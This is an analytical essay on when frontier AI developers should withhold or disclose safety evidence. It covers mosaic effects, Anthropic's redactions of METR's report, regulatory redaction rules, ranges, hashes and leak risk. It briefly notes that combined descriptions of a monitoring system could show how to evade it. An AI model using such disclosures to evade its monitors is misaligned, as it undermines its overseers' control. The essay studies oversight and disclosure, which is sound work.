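A working description of a training method belongs in the single-item group because a rival with its own chips and staff can try the method without another disclosure from the same developer. A list of bottlenecks is similar, since a rival can use it to decide which problems to work on first. For these items, asking what else an adversary might know is mostly a way to check whether the information is already known outside the developer.

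Figures are harder to classify. GPT-4's training compute would have been useful to competitors by itself, because it would have given them a rough idea of what it cost to match the model. They could also have combined it with GPT-4's scores to estimate how efficient OpenAI's methods were. An estimate of algorithmic progress might help a rival decide whether to invest in research or in chips, or it might be of little use without a date or a particular model to match it with. Anthropic and METR can see which is true, but outsiders can't tell from the heading "algorithmic progress estimates".

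If a figure is sensitive by itself, the reviewer needs to know who could use it and how. If it's sensitive only in combination with other facts, the reviewer also needs to know what those facts are, whether they are already public, and whether hiding one of them instead would leave readers better informed. METR's four criteria cover the strength of the stated reason but don't separately require a developer to identify the combination. That probably made little difference in 2025, because the redactions were small and METR found nearly all of them immaterial, but it matters more when the redactions include most of the best evidence.

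A developer's view of what is sensitive can also change quickly. Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve and his upper limit on training compute about a month after METR's assessment. METR had also seen pretraining metrics, but it isn't public whether Anthropic had redacted any of the figures Kaplan later published. If it had, it decided within weeks that the benefit of publishing them outweighed the help to competitors. If not, it must consider the evidence it did redact more sensitive than a loss curve for models it hasn't released.

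### The House of Commons request

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the complete METR report. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne set a deadline of 4 December and asked Anthropic to explain each redaction if it refused. That explanation might have shown which redactions protected facts that were sensitive on their own and which protected facts that were sensitive only in combination.

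Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on the day of the deadline and gave one explanation for all the redactions. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that they removed confidential information that was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". She also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

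Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, had made much the same case a month earlier. As Brinsa recounts, he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. If AI research is already moving dangerously fast, helping every developer speed up is bad for the public as well as for Anthropic's commercial interests, and publishing the evidence could worsen the problem that METR was measuring. The argument is strongest for details that a rival could act on, such as where the bottlenecks are, and much weaker for evidence that only shows how fast Anthropic is moving, since METR has already published its estimate.

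Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, answered the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but pointed out that it did not rule out sharing it with a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

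Byrne's second request exposed a gap in Anthropic's reply. White had explained why competitors shouldn't see the evidence, but a committee of MPs isn't a competitor. To refuse a confidential copy on the same grounds, Anthropic would have to argue that the committee might leak or publish the material. There is some basis for that concern, because in 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and published about 250 pages of them. But Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting members read the documents under supervision without keeping copies.

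In her letter, White also gave the committee a reason to want the evidence. She cited proposals by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for AI safety legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. To set such a limit, legislators would need to know how to measure the speed of improvement and how much of it comes from AI. Anthropic had redacted some of the measures that METR found most useful for that purpose.

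In the United States, Mowshowitz has backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A Commons committee can also formally order people in the UK to produce documents, although it has little practical power to punish a refusal. As of 5 December, Byrne had only made a request, with a new deadline of 11 December.

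## The argument for blanket withholding, premise by premise

Anthropic gave the Commons committee one reason for every redaction in METR's assessment, but it did let METR publish the rest. The mosaic argument in its extended form would have justified publishing none of it. No AI developer appears to have made that argument in public, so the version below is a reconstruction that tries to make it as strong as possible:

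1. Facts that developers disclose about their models can reveal more together than separately.
2. Some rival or attacker is able to combine them, and will.
3. The facts a developer is thinking of withholding would add to what that rival or attacker already has.
4. The resulting harm would be greater than the benefit of disclosure.
5. Nobody can tell in advance which facts will matter.

The conclusion is that the developer should withhold the whole category, including its test results, risk reports and compute figures. If the first four premises are true of a particular fact, they justify withholding that fact, but only the fifth justifies withholding the rest of the category.

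### Who gains from combining the facts

Some disclosures about AI models reveal more together than separately, such as the growth in effective compute and the growth in training operations. Many others are useful by themselves or repeat what is already known. This does not seriously weaken the case for blanket withholding. Its defenders need only some of the facts to combine, and they can say that nobody knows which ones do.

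Rival laboratories can clearly combine disclosures, since members of a public forum did so when Kaplan disclosed his limit on training compute. It is harder to show that attackers do this. Nobody appears to have traced an attack to a combination of AI safety disclosures, but attackers rarely explain how they chose a target, and AI agents have made the searching easier. Research agents that send their queries in the open may also reveal what their user is working on, a privacy problem that *MosaicLeaks* (2026) examines. The second premise is close to certain for rivals and plausible for skilled hackers, but the results of the laboratory trial make it doubtful for novices in biology.

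Whether a withheld fact would add anything depends on what others already know or would soon discover, and in AI several people often discover the same idea. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an example in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently found that the model did better if it wrote out its reasoning, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the idea before they trained it. Keeping such an idea secret would have gained very little time.

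People who favour secrecy reply that mentioning even a public fact can create an attention hazard. Conjecture, a London AI company that published its internal secrecy policy in 2022, presumes that it is hazardous to let outsiders know it uses a particular technique to train networks faster, even if the technique is already in the literature. This is a fair point about techniques, but it applies less to much of what appears in a risk report. A rival who reads that a monitor missed a third of the test cases doesn't learn which training methods are worth trying.

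### When a competitor's gain harms the public

Suppose Larch publishes a figure that reveals that a cheaper training method exists, and a rival finds the method and saves $50 million. Larch loses part of its lead, but its customers may get lower prices. Larch has a good reason to keep the figure secret, but so far the public has no reason to want that.

The public has an indirect interest in protecting trade secrets, because companies may invest less in research if they expect others to copy it. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), reviewed the economics and found that a general rule requiring more openness could speed up or slow down progress. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, compare AI with computer security, where companies long made the same objection to transparency. They observe that transparency has grown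 anyway and doesn't seem to have crippled the industry.

Developers have other private reasons to stay silent. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) asked what would protect a developer from legal or reputational consequences if it disclosed a risk before it had a remedy. Without such protection, a developer may suppress information that would help everyone prepare.

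A competitor's gain becomes a public harm if it makes AI development more dangerous. Bostrom thought the most important way this could happen was through a narrower gap between developers. He gave the example of a safety mechanism that takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of an AI system works. A developer with a two-year lead can do this work and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead may have to choose between skipping it and letting someone less careful go first. He expected openness to have only a modest effect on the overall speed of AI progress.

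Emery-Xu, Park and Trager built a model of such a race to find out whether it is safer when developers know each other's capabilities. An earlier model, by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, had suggested that this knowledge could be dangerous, because developers who learn that they are close may cut corners to get ahead. But that model assumed that the more capable developer always wins. In the newer model, luck also affects who wins, and a parameter called decisiveness controls how much.

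A simple formula shows why luck matters. It sets a developer's chance of winning equal to its capability raised to the power *d*, divided by the sum of the same quantity for both developers. If *d* is 1, a 10% advantage in capability gives a 52% chance of winning, which hardly justifies risking an accident. The chance rises to 72% if *d* is 10 and to 99% if *d* is 50, so cutting corners becomes much more tempting.

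Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, secrecy is more dangerous because a developer may wrongly believe it is behind and take risks to catch up. They warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

Leads in AI development haven't looked very decisive so far. DeepSeek, for instance, roughly matched o1 within months. That could change if AI starts to speed up its own development, because a small lead might then grow into a large one. McCandlish's argument that METR's redacted evidence could help other laboratories go faster is therefore stronger than the same argument would be for a benchmark score. But it also depends on the faster laboratories being more dangerous, and on that danger outweighing the evidence's value for oversight. A developer has an interest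 in describing its private losses as public dangers, so outsiders should expect it to explain both points.

### What combination does for overseers

Regulators, journalists and outside researchers rarely see a developer's internal data, so they compare its public statements with each other. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025) quotes an analyst who tried to work out whether OpenAI's o1-preview met the company's own definition of "high" biological risk. The published results came from multiple-choice tests. The analyst couldn't tell from them whether the model met the definition, and wasn't sure that OpenAI could either. Finding this weakness required both the results and the definition.

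Bostrom suggested that outside checking may be especially useful for safety because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. They get frequent, objective feedback on whether it works, but much less on whether it is safe.

A case from 2026 shows in more detail how outsiders use combinations. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) made three claims about the speed of its research:

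- Scores on the company's benchmark index had begun rising between 1.9 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which model marks the start of the new trend.
- Technical staff thought that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI.
- AI was nevertheless speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by less than a factor of 2, the threshold in its safety policy.

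Anthropic added that staff productivity would have to rise by roughly ten times as much, or about fortyfold, to double overall progress. If progress is proportional to productivity raised to some exponent, with computing power held fixed, outsiders can calculate from this remark that the exponent is about 0.19, which Anthropic didn't state. That is low compared with outside estimates, and the conclusion that AI's effect was below 2 depends on it.

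| Source of the estimate | Power | Effect of a fourfold productivity gain on progress | Productivity gain needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by Anthropic's remark | 0.19 | 1.3 times | 40 times |
| Implied by Ryan Greenblatt's estimate | 0.40 | 1.75 times | 5.6 times |
| Formula Tadepalli used | 0.55 | 2.1 times | 3.5 times |

Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), he asked what Anthropic meant by productivity. On one straightforward reading, AI helps the company as much as it would help to have its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour without AI. As his title suggests, he would have expected much faster AI progress if he had believed this.

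Later disclosures made Anthropic's conclusion more plausible. In July, METR (2026) used published figures on code output to estimate how much more productive AI was making the company's researchers, and one version of the estimate was 2.3 to 2.7 times. Even with a power of 0.55, that gain would speed up progress by only 1.6 to 1.7 times, so Anthropic may have been right that the effect was below 2 and its staff may have been too optimistic.

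The code figures are weak evidence too. METR noted that AI might write more than twice as much code as a person for the same function, and that some of the extra code might be barely useful. It thought Anthropic's internal data could resolve at least some of the uncertainty. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Staff surveys also have problems. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR said that in previous research it had found it difficult to get calibrated answers to similar questions.

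The three statements were more useful together than separately to anyone checking Anthropic's reasoning. If the company had withheld the benchmark trend, outsiders would not have known that its models had started improving faster. If it had withheld the staff estimate, they would have had little evidence for testing the claim that AI's contribution was small. If it had published only the trend and the estimate, they would have had no claim to hold it to.

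Outsiders noticed that the model's training compute was missing. Without it, they couldn't tell whether the jump in scores came from faster research or just from a much larger training run. A single total would have helped only partly. Epoch AI warns that operations used to train a model to reason appear to improve it much more than the same number used for pretraining, so a total can understate a model's capabilities. Outsiders could at least compare Anthropic's trend with a public one. On Epoch AI's index, the best score from any developer has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, as it did in the two years before. An acceleration at one company may therefore have industry-wide causes.

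None of the three statements would have told a rival how to make a better model. Anthropic attributed the jump to human research and kept the details secret, though it told external reviewers more. It admitted that this was its most direct evidence and the hardest to substantiate in public. A rival would have wanted those details much more than the survey result. But the secrecy also meant that readers couldn't check the claim that people, not AI, were responsible for the jump.

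### How large the benefit is

Christiano made what he called a wild guess that sharing information about what AI models can do has benefits five to ten times larger than the harm it does by speeding up progress. He had a stake in the question, because his organisation had set up the evaluation team that later became METR. The number deserves little weight, but others can assess the reasons he gave for it.

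Researchers who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do, so published results mainly inform people outside the field, including the officials who might regulate it. Money and effort spent on AI earlier are also partly unavailable later. Christiano guessed that bringing AI progress forward by one day, through better AI agents, would slow later progress by half a day. He also guessed that a day of preparation is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful. On these figures, the half day gained later is worth as much as the day lost now, so the acceleration causes no net loss. The result depends heavily on the first guess, for which he accepted anything from 0 to 0.9 days. At 0 the day is lost, and at 0.9 the time gained later is worth 1.8 times the day lost.

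All this assumes that somebody will act on the information. If governments and developers would ignore it, publishing evidence of danger helps rivals without protecting anyone. There is some evidence that they do respond, such as the US government's reported intervention over the hacking abilities of Fable 5, but it isn't clear that public disclosure prompted it. The benefit of disclosure is probably large for evidence that bears on an upcoming decision, and small for a figure that nobody outside the company would use.

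### If nobody can tell which facts matter

The fifth premise has serious defenders, although they were mainly thinking about research ideas. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI do what people intend, announced that it would keep most of its results internal. It would release a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

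MIRI (2018) explained the policy with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds, makes errors easier to control but never makes a computer faster. MIRI would want to distribute a safety insight like that as widely as possible. Probability theory, by contrast, can't identify a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI thought it was very hard to predict which kind of insight its own work would produce, because the consequences might take five or ten years to appear. It concluded that it should be cautious and delay publication, possibly for a very long time.

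MIRI also found that its researchers thought more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't have to first consider the dangers of every idea. MIRI accepted that the policy would make collaboration harder. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the policy would at least generate data about the consequences of secrecy. But secrecy makes such data hard to collect, because outsiders can't judge what the unpublished work would have achieved or whom it would have harmed.

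Conjecture reasoned similarly in its policy that some leaks do little damage and others a great deal, and that it usually isn't clear beforehand which are which. Any new project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities starts as a secret, known only to the people on a written list. The company keeps these lists short because secrets are hard to keep in a group. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 21%.

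In 2024, Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, took the most extreme position, arguing that people should share nearly all ideas and results about AI only in private, with trusted alignment researchers. She reasoned that far more people are trying to build powerful AI than to make it safe, so an idea useful for both will mostly help the larger group.

These arguments are much stronger for methods than for safety evidence. Conjecture's policy covers only information that could speed up AI capabilities and explicitly excludes damage to its reputation, so it gives no reason to hide an embarrassing test result. MIRI was withholding its own theories and had no commercial model to report on. Leake's proposal, read literally, covers test results, but she also encouraged posts that help AI developers realise their safety plans won't work, and some failed safety tests would do that.

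Supporters of openness also separate what should be published from what can be withheld, but they differ on where to divide the two. Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques was "unambiguously good" if it didn't reveal too much else, but that openness about capabilities had mixed effects. Christiano was willing to publish test results even when they revealed small improvements in the design of AI agents. Navaie compares safety evidence with drug trial records. Drug companies publish their trial protocols and data on harmful side effects, but not how they make the drug.

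If nobody can tell which facts matter, a company that sells AI would have to withhold far more than risk reports. Larch would have to stop publishing prices and job advertisements, since these can also give rivals clues. It would even have to stop letting customers use its models, because rivals could train on the outputs. Pozen criticised government mosaic claims for the same lack of a limit.

Real developers do all these things and also publish system cards. They evidently think they can tell which facts matter well enough to take the risk. Someone like Leake could answer that the developers are reckless and should stop. That answer is consistent, but a developer can't give it if it publishes whatever helps sell its products and says that only its safety information is too unpredictable to release.

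A better reply is that publication is irreversible. Hall and colleagues describe how companies such as AOL and Netflix released user data they believed was anonymous. Researchers then identified some of the users, and nobody could undo the release. A developer that withholds a finding today can still publish it next year. If the worst outcome is a catastrophe, even a small chance of contributing to it may be too much.

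The strength of this reply depends on how large the harm is and how well reviewers can spot the finding that would cause it. Suppose Larch has 100 findings, and publishing each would bring the public a benefit of 5. One of them would also complete a dangerous picture. A reviewer who can't be sure which one it is sets aside the 20 most worrying, and has a 90% chance of including it.

| Policy | Expected result if the harm is 1,000 | Expected result if the harm is 10,000 |
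|---|---|---|
| Publish all 100 findings | −500 | −9,500 |
| Publish the 80 the reviewer clears | +300 | −600 |
| Publish nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the harm is 1,000, even an imperfect reviewer is good enough to make blanket withholding the wrong policy, but if it is 10,000, blanket withholding is better unless the reviewer's chance of missing the dangerous finding is below 4%. So if the possible harm is large enough, the argument for blanket withholding can hold even when reviewers know something about which facts matter. There is little evidence on how accurate such reviewers are. The bird flu board split 12 to 6 over a single paper that all its members could read in full, which suggests that even experts can find these judgements hard.

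The table gives "publish nothing" a score of 0, which assumes that secrecy can't cause a disaster. Christiano argued that limiting public understanding of AI could itself be catastrophic, so there is no safe default. A developer or government that underestimates a model may give it too much access or guard it too lightly, and either mistake can also be irreversible.

Computer security offers some support for this view. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but they argue that relying on secrecy is risky because a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it. Security researchers usually report a flaw to the system's maker first and to the public later. The comparison has limits, since flaws in AI models may be harder to fix, and Hall and colleagues acknowledge that fears of human extinction have no counterpart in computer security.

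In the example with a harm of 10,000, suppose that secrecy could allow an equally large disaster that the 80 cleared findings would have prevented. If the chance of that disaster is above 6%, publishing nothing has an expected result below −600, which is worse than publishing the 80. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance for a real developer, or of how often its reviewers would miss a dangerous finding, so an appeal to caution doesn't settle which policy is safer.

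## Ways to withhold part and disclose the rest

A developer can remove parts of a document and publish the rest. Laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice all provide for this. None of the three texts mentions the mosaic effect, but all of them could cover it.

### What the rules allow

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a frontier model. The law, reproduced in the AGORA collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets a developer make redactions "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character and justification of each redaction,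 as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

Suppose Larch redacts its chip count because rivals could combine it with public figures to work out a trade secret. The clause doesn't require the redacted passage to be the secret itself, so harm from combination probably counts. But the redaction is hard to call necessary if rivals can already find the secret another way, or if removing a less useful passage would protect it equally well. In that respect the clause resembles FOIA's segregability requirement.

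SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model provides if substantially similar information is already public. The law's redaction clause has no such exception, although the word "necessary" arguably implies one.

SB 53 does not assign any official to review redactions. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the penalty covers. The attorney general would first need a reason to suspect a bad redaction. An employee who works on the most serious risks could provide one, since the law protects such employees when they report violations. The redaction clause covers only what a developer publishes to comply with the law, so it doesn't apply to METR's reports.

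New York's RAISE Act has almost the same clause. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amended version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to implement the law. The office doesn't automatically receive the unredacted text, but regulations under the act could require a developer to say when a redaction depends on a combination of facts.

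The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is voluntary, and developers can comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. They may leave out material that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The first exception could easily cover details that undermine safeguards only in combination, such as two descriptions of a monitoring system that together show how to evade it. The code doesn't require the public summaries to say what was left out.

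The code requires signatories to send the model report to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so a developer can't show only flattering examples. Officials can then compare the full report with the public summary.

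Whether they do so depends on how many qualified people the office has. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the experts who led the drafting supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

### Ranges and delay

Replacing an exact figure with a range works well when readers only need to know which side of a threshold the figure is on. For example, if Larch discloses "between 10^25 and 10^26" operations, the public can tell that its model is below SB 53's threshold of 10^26, while the true figure could be anywhere in a tenfold range. "Between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26" is a narrower range, but it includes the threshold, so the public couldn't tell which side the model is on.

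Readers can also combine ranges. If one document puts a model's cost between $40 million and $80 million, and another puts it between $70 million and $120 million, someone who reads both can tell that it cost between $70 million and $80 million. A developer can prevent this by choosing fixed bands in advance and using them everywhere.

A range can mislead when the true figure is close to one end. Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", which hid how close its private estimate was to 2. A published range of 1.5 to 2.5 would have shown readers that the speedup might already have passed 2.

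Delay works better for facts that lose their value, such as a launch date or a software flaw that engineers are about to fix. It offers less protection for figures that outsiders can project forward. Epoch AI found that training compute typically grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year, so a rival that learns last year's figure can multiply it by that factor to get a rough estimate for this year. Delay doesn't help with instructions that stay dangerous, such as a working method for making a pathogen.

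Readers may get delayed information after they needed it. If Larch releases a model in March and publishes its safety test results in September, customers will have relied on the model for six months without seeing the results. So a developer has a much better case for delaying a compute figure than a test result. It should also decide at the start when the delay will end, for example when a fix has reached most users, because otherwise it may never revisit the decision.

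### Reviewers who attest to what they saw

A developer can also let an outsider read the full text and publish a statement about it. The reviewer might confirm that nothing was removed without being marked, that the removed passages fit the stated reasons, or that they don't affect the conclusions. These are separate findings, since a redaction can fit a legitimate reason and still hide the best evidence against the company.

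METR's study of four companies in early 2026 shows how much the wording of a statement about redactions matters. METR wrote that judging whether removed material was relevant to its conclusions was subjective. It also disclosed that companies had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it had not noted these removals or qualified its general statement about redactions to reflect them. The statement could therefore be true even though the public had less reason than METR to believe the conclusions.

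METR gave the companies a draft one week before it planned to publish, to notify them and not to ask for approval. It made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments. OpenAI had more control over the text under the arrangement for METR's earlier GPT-5 evaluation. Sato thought such a review was reasonable for a public document that METR didn't intend as "a robust formal oversight artifact". If a regulator relied on the document, a developer's power to remove findings would be much harder to defend.

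For a mosaic claim, the reviewer also needs to know which combination the developer is worried about. Suppose Larch tells a reviewer that its chip count and a public job advertisement together reveal a new training method. The reviewer can look up the advertisement, try to infer the method, and check whether that is already possible without the chip count. The public statement could then be short: "Larch identified a specific combination, and we agree that the redacted figure is a necessary part of it." A reader would learn that someone had tested the claim, but not what the method was.

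This review takes skilled people and a lot of time, and different reviewers may check different things. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) mentions two attempts to standardise the work. AEF-1 is a standard for outside evaluators' independence, access and transparency. STREAM covers what companies should report to show that their evaluations are rigorous, so far mainly for chemical and biological weapons. Reviewers can't use either standard to judge how valuable a particular fact is to a competitor.

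### Reporting to governments and other developers

Tiered reporting sends different information to different recipients, so that dangerous material reaches only people who have a use for it. Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed such a system in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), with governments, other developers and independent experts as the main recipients. For example, an expert in biological weapons might see the dangerous part of a test, while a regulator sees the full results and the developer's reasoning, and the public sees a summary.

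California and New York already use a simple form of limited disclosure. Large developers must send the state quarterly summaries of risk from internal use of their models. Both states exempt these summaries from public records requests and limit which officials may read them. Starting in 2027, California will also publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on serious safety incidents.

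Incidents will be hard to anonymise because so few companies are large enough to have to report them. If a report counts three incidents and two companies have already announced one each, journalists only have to work out who had the third. The law requires the state to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, so officials will have to check what each report would reveal when combined with public information before publishing it.

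Governments can also benefit from combining information. A regulator that receives reports from several developers might notice that the same safeguard failed at three of them, even if each company thought its own failure was isolated. Neither the public nor any one company could make that connection, which is a strong reason to send a regulator findings that look minor. But this helps only if officials read the reports and act on them.

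Developers can also warn each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and in 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing is useful when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, because the companies can fix it before the public learns the details.

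Sharing information only among AI companies is a poor way to disclose compute figures or training methods, since the recipients are the competitors best able to use them. Competition law also limits what rivals may tell each other about their plans. Outsiders can't check whether the companies have shared everything they should, or whether they have agreed to keep an embarrassing weakness secret.

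### Hashes

Cryptography lets people check some facts without publishing them. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and the same text always gives the same string. The only known practical way to recover the text from the string is to guess it.

Suppose a biologist wants to know whether a model can answer a dangerous question but doesn't want to publish the answer. She publishes the question and the hash of the answer. Larch puts the question to its model, hashes the response and compares the two hashes. If they match, the model got it right. Paul Bricman proposed tests like this, which he called hashmarks, in 2023.

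The method protects only answers that are hard to guess. If the answer is one of 20,000 gene names, a computer that tries a million names a second will find it within 0.02 seconds. A deliberately slow hash function that takes one second per guess raises this to about five and a half hours. If the biologist instead hashes the answers to three such questions together, there are 8 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at one second each would take about 250,000 years.

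But Larch then learns only whether the model got all three answers right. The model must also give each answer in exactly the expected form, so the method doesn't work for an essay or a laboratory plan. The questions are still public, and they show attackers what an expert thought worth asking.

Hashes could also make the duty to keep unredacted text easier to enforce. When Larch publishes a redacted report, it could publish a hash of the full version combined with a long random string, which it would keep with the text. Without the string, readers could guess a redacted number and test each guess against the hash. If the attorney general asked for the full version four years later, anyone holding the text and the string could confirm that Larch hadn't changed the text, though not that the redaction was justified. Neither California nor New York requires companies to publish a hash, although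 doing so would cost almost nothing.

### A running record of releases

All these methods are easier to use well if a developer knows what it has already disclosed. It could keep a running record of its disclosures and judge each new one against everything already public. This would be much like a privacy budget, which is the total privacy loss that a statistical agency allows itself under differential privacy.

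The record would begin with a short list of conclusions the developer wants to protect, such as its training compute or a weakness in its monitoring. A list of everything the developer has published would be far less useful on its own, because a reviewer wouldn't know which combinations to look for. Under each conclusion, staff would enter the relevant public facts, including facts from conference talks, job advertisements and statements by suppliers and evaluators. They would then estimate how closely an outsider could infer the conclusion and who would benefit from knowing it.

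To test a new disclosure, the developer could ask someone who doesn't know the secret to guess it from the public facts, with and without the proposed addition. An AI agent could repeat this many times at low cost, provided it had never seen the company's internal documents. If the addition didn't bring the guesses closer to the truth, the developer would have some evidence that it was safe to disclose. But a rival's engineers might notice something the agent missed, and the test covers only the secrets on the list.

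The analogy with a privacy budget is weakest in how disclosures add up. In the earlier example of Larch's compute, the third figure revealed far more than the first, so the developer can't subtract a fixed amount from the budget for each figure. It has to recalculate what outsiders can infer from all the public information each time it discloses a figure, and again when someone else publishes a relevant fact.

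A privacy budget also runs out. If Larch used up its allowance on product announcements, it might say it had no room left for a safety finding. To prevent this, the record should show each disclosure's public value as well as its risk, and reviewers should consider withholding a planned marketing claim before they withhold safety evidence. Entries also need to expire, since a compute figure for a five-year-old model reveals little about the current one.

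The record would itself be extremely sensitive because it would list the company's most valuable secrets along with the public clues to each. Anyone who stole it would learn what to look for and where to look. The case for classification by compilation is therefore much stronger for this record than for a collection of press releases. The company could keep the entries for different secrets apart, but staff might then miss a connection between them. For most developers, recording perhaps a dozen important conclusions would be more realistic than trying to track everything.

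### Deciding whether to publish a compute range

Suppose Larch has already announced that it trained a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a published peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. Larch hasn't disclosed its utilisation, but outsiders assume it was between 30% and 50%, which gives a total between 4.7 × 10^25 and 7.8 × 10^25 operations. Larch is deciding whether to publish a range of 10^25 to 10^26.

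If the 90 days included every stage of training, a competent rival would learn almost nothing from the range. The total would exceed 10^26 only if utilisation were above 64%, and few outsiders would expect it to be that high. Larch should publish the range because withholding it would protect no secret, and publishing it would help readers who can't do the calculation and give everyone a statement to hold the company to.

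Suppose the 90 days covered only pretraining and the true total is 8 × 10^25 operations. The decision is then less obvious. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and other later training towards its threshold, so readers can't tell whether the full total is above 10^26. But if Larch published the total, a rival could subtract the pretraining estimate to learn how much compute Larch used for later training.

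| What Larch publishes | Is the total below 10^26? | Later training, as a rival could infer it (× 10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Unknown | No upper limit |
| Between 10^25 and 10^26 | Yes | 0 to 5.3 |
| Between 7 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 | Yes | 0 to 4.3 |
| Exactly 8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.2 to 3.3 |

The widest range is enough to settle the legal question, but the rival still can't tell whether later training was a tiny part of the total or more than half of it. Disclosing the exact total would reduce the rival's uncertainty somewhat without helping the public much more.

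Publishing the exact total is riskier if a Larch engineer has mentioned at a conference that pretraining ran at 40% utilisation. A rival can then calculate that pretraining took 6.2 × 10^25 operations and subtract this from the total to find that later training took 1.8 × 10^25. If Larch publishes the widest range instead, the rival learns only that later training took at most 3.8 × 10^25. A good record of releases would include the conference remark, which a reviewer would miss by looking only at the proposed sentence.

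On these facts, Larch should publish the wide range and give the exact figure to a regulator that needs it. If a rival couldn't benefit from knowing the amount spent on later training, Larch would have no reason to withhold the exact figure from the public.

### Leaks

Confidential access protects information only if the recipient keeps it secure. METR's *Updates* page describes two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed the organisation's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes precautions such as yearly security audits, regular reviews of who has access, and a system that escalates any alert left unresolved for 12 hours. These precautions make a leak less likely but cannot rule one out.

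A developer should compare the risk that reviewers will leak a secret with the risk it already accepts from its own staff. If 200 Larch employees know a secret, showing it to five reviewers raises the number of people who could leak it by 2.5%. Unless the reviewers are much more careless than the staff, or much more attractive to spies, that increase is a weak reason to refuse them access. The reason is stronger if only four people know the secret, because five reviewers would more than double that number.

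Government files are a bigger target than any one developer's because a thief who copied them all could learn secrets from several companies. The EU's code was drafted on the assumption that between 5 and 15 developers would have to follow the AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models. These developers' reports to the AI Office must cover any new architectures or training techniques that officials need to know about to understand how the risks are changing.

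Developers can reduce the risk and still allow oversight. They can have officials read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices, and they can leave out details that don't affect the safety question. An inspector who wants to know how often a monitor fails needs the test cases and the results, but probably not the code for training the model. A parliamentary committee that asks for confidential access may need even less.

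### Reviewers who depend on access

Reviewers may also be lenient with a company whose cooperation they need. METR takes no money from AI companies, can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, and discloses any conflicts of interest it can't resolve. But the companies give it significant free access to their models, and much of its work also requires them to share internal information.

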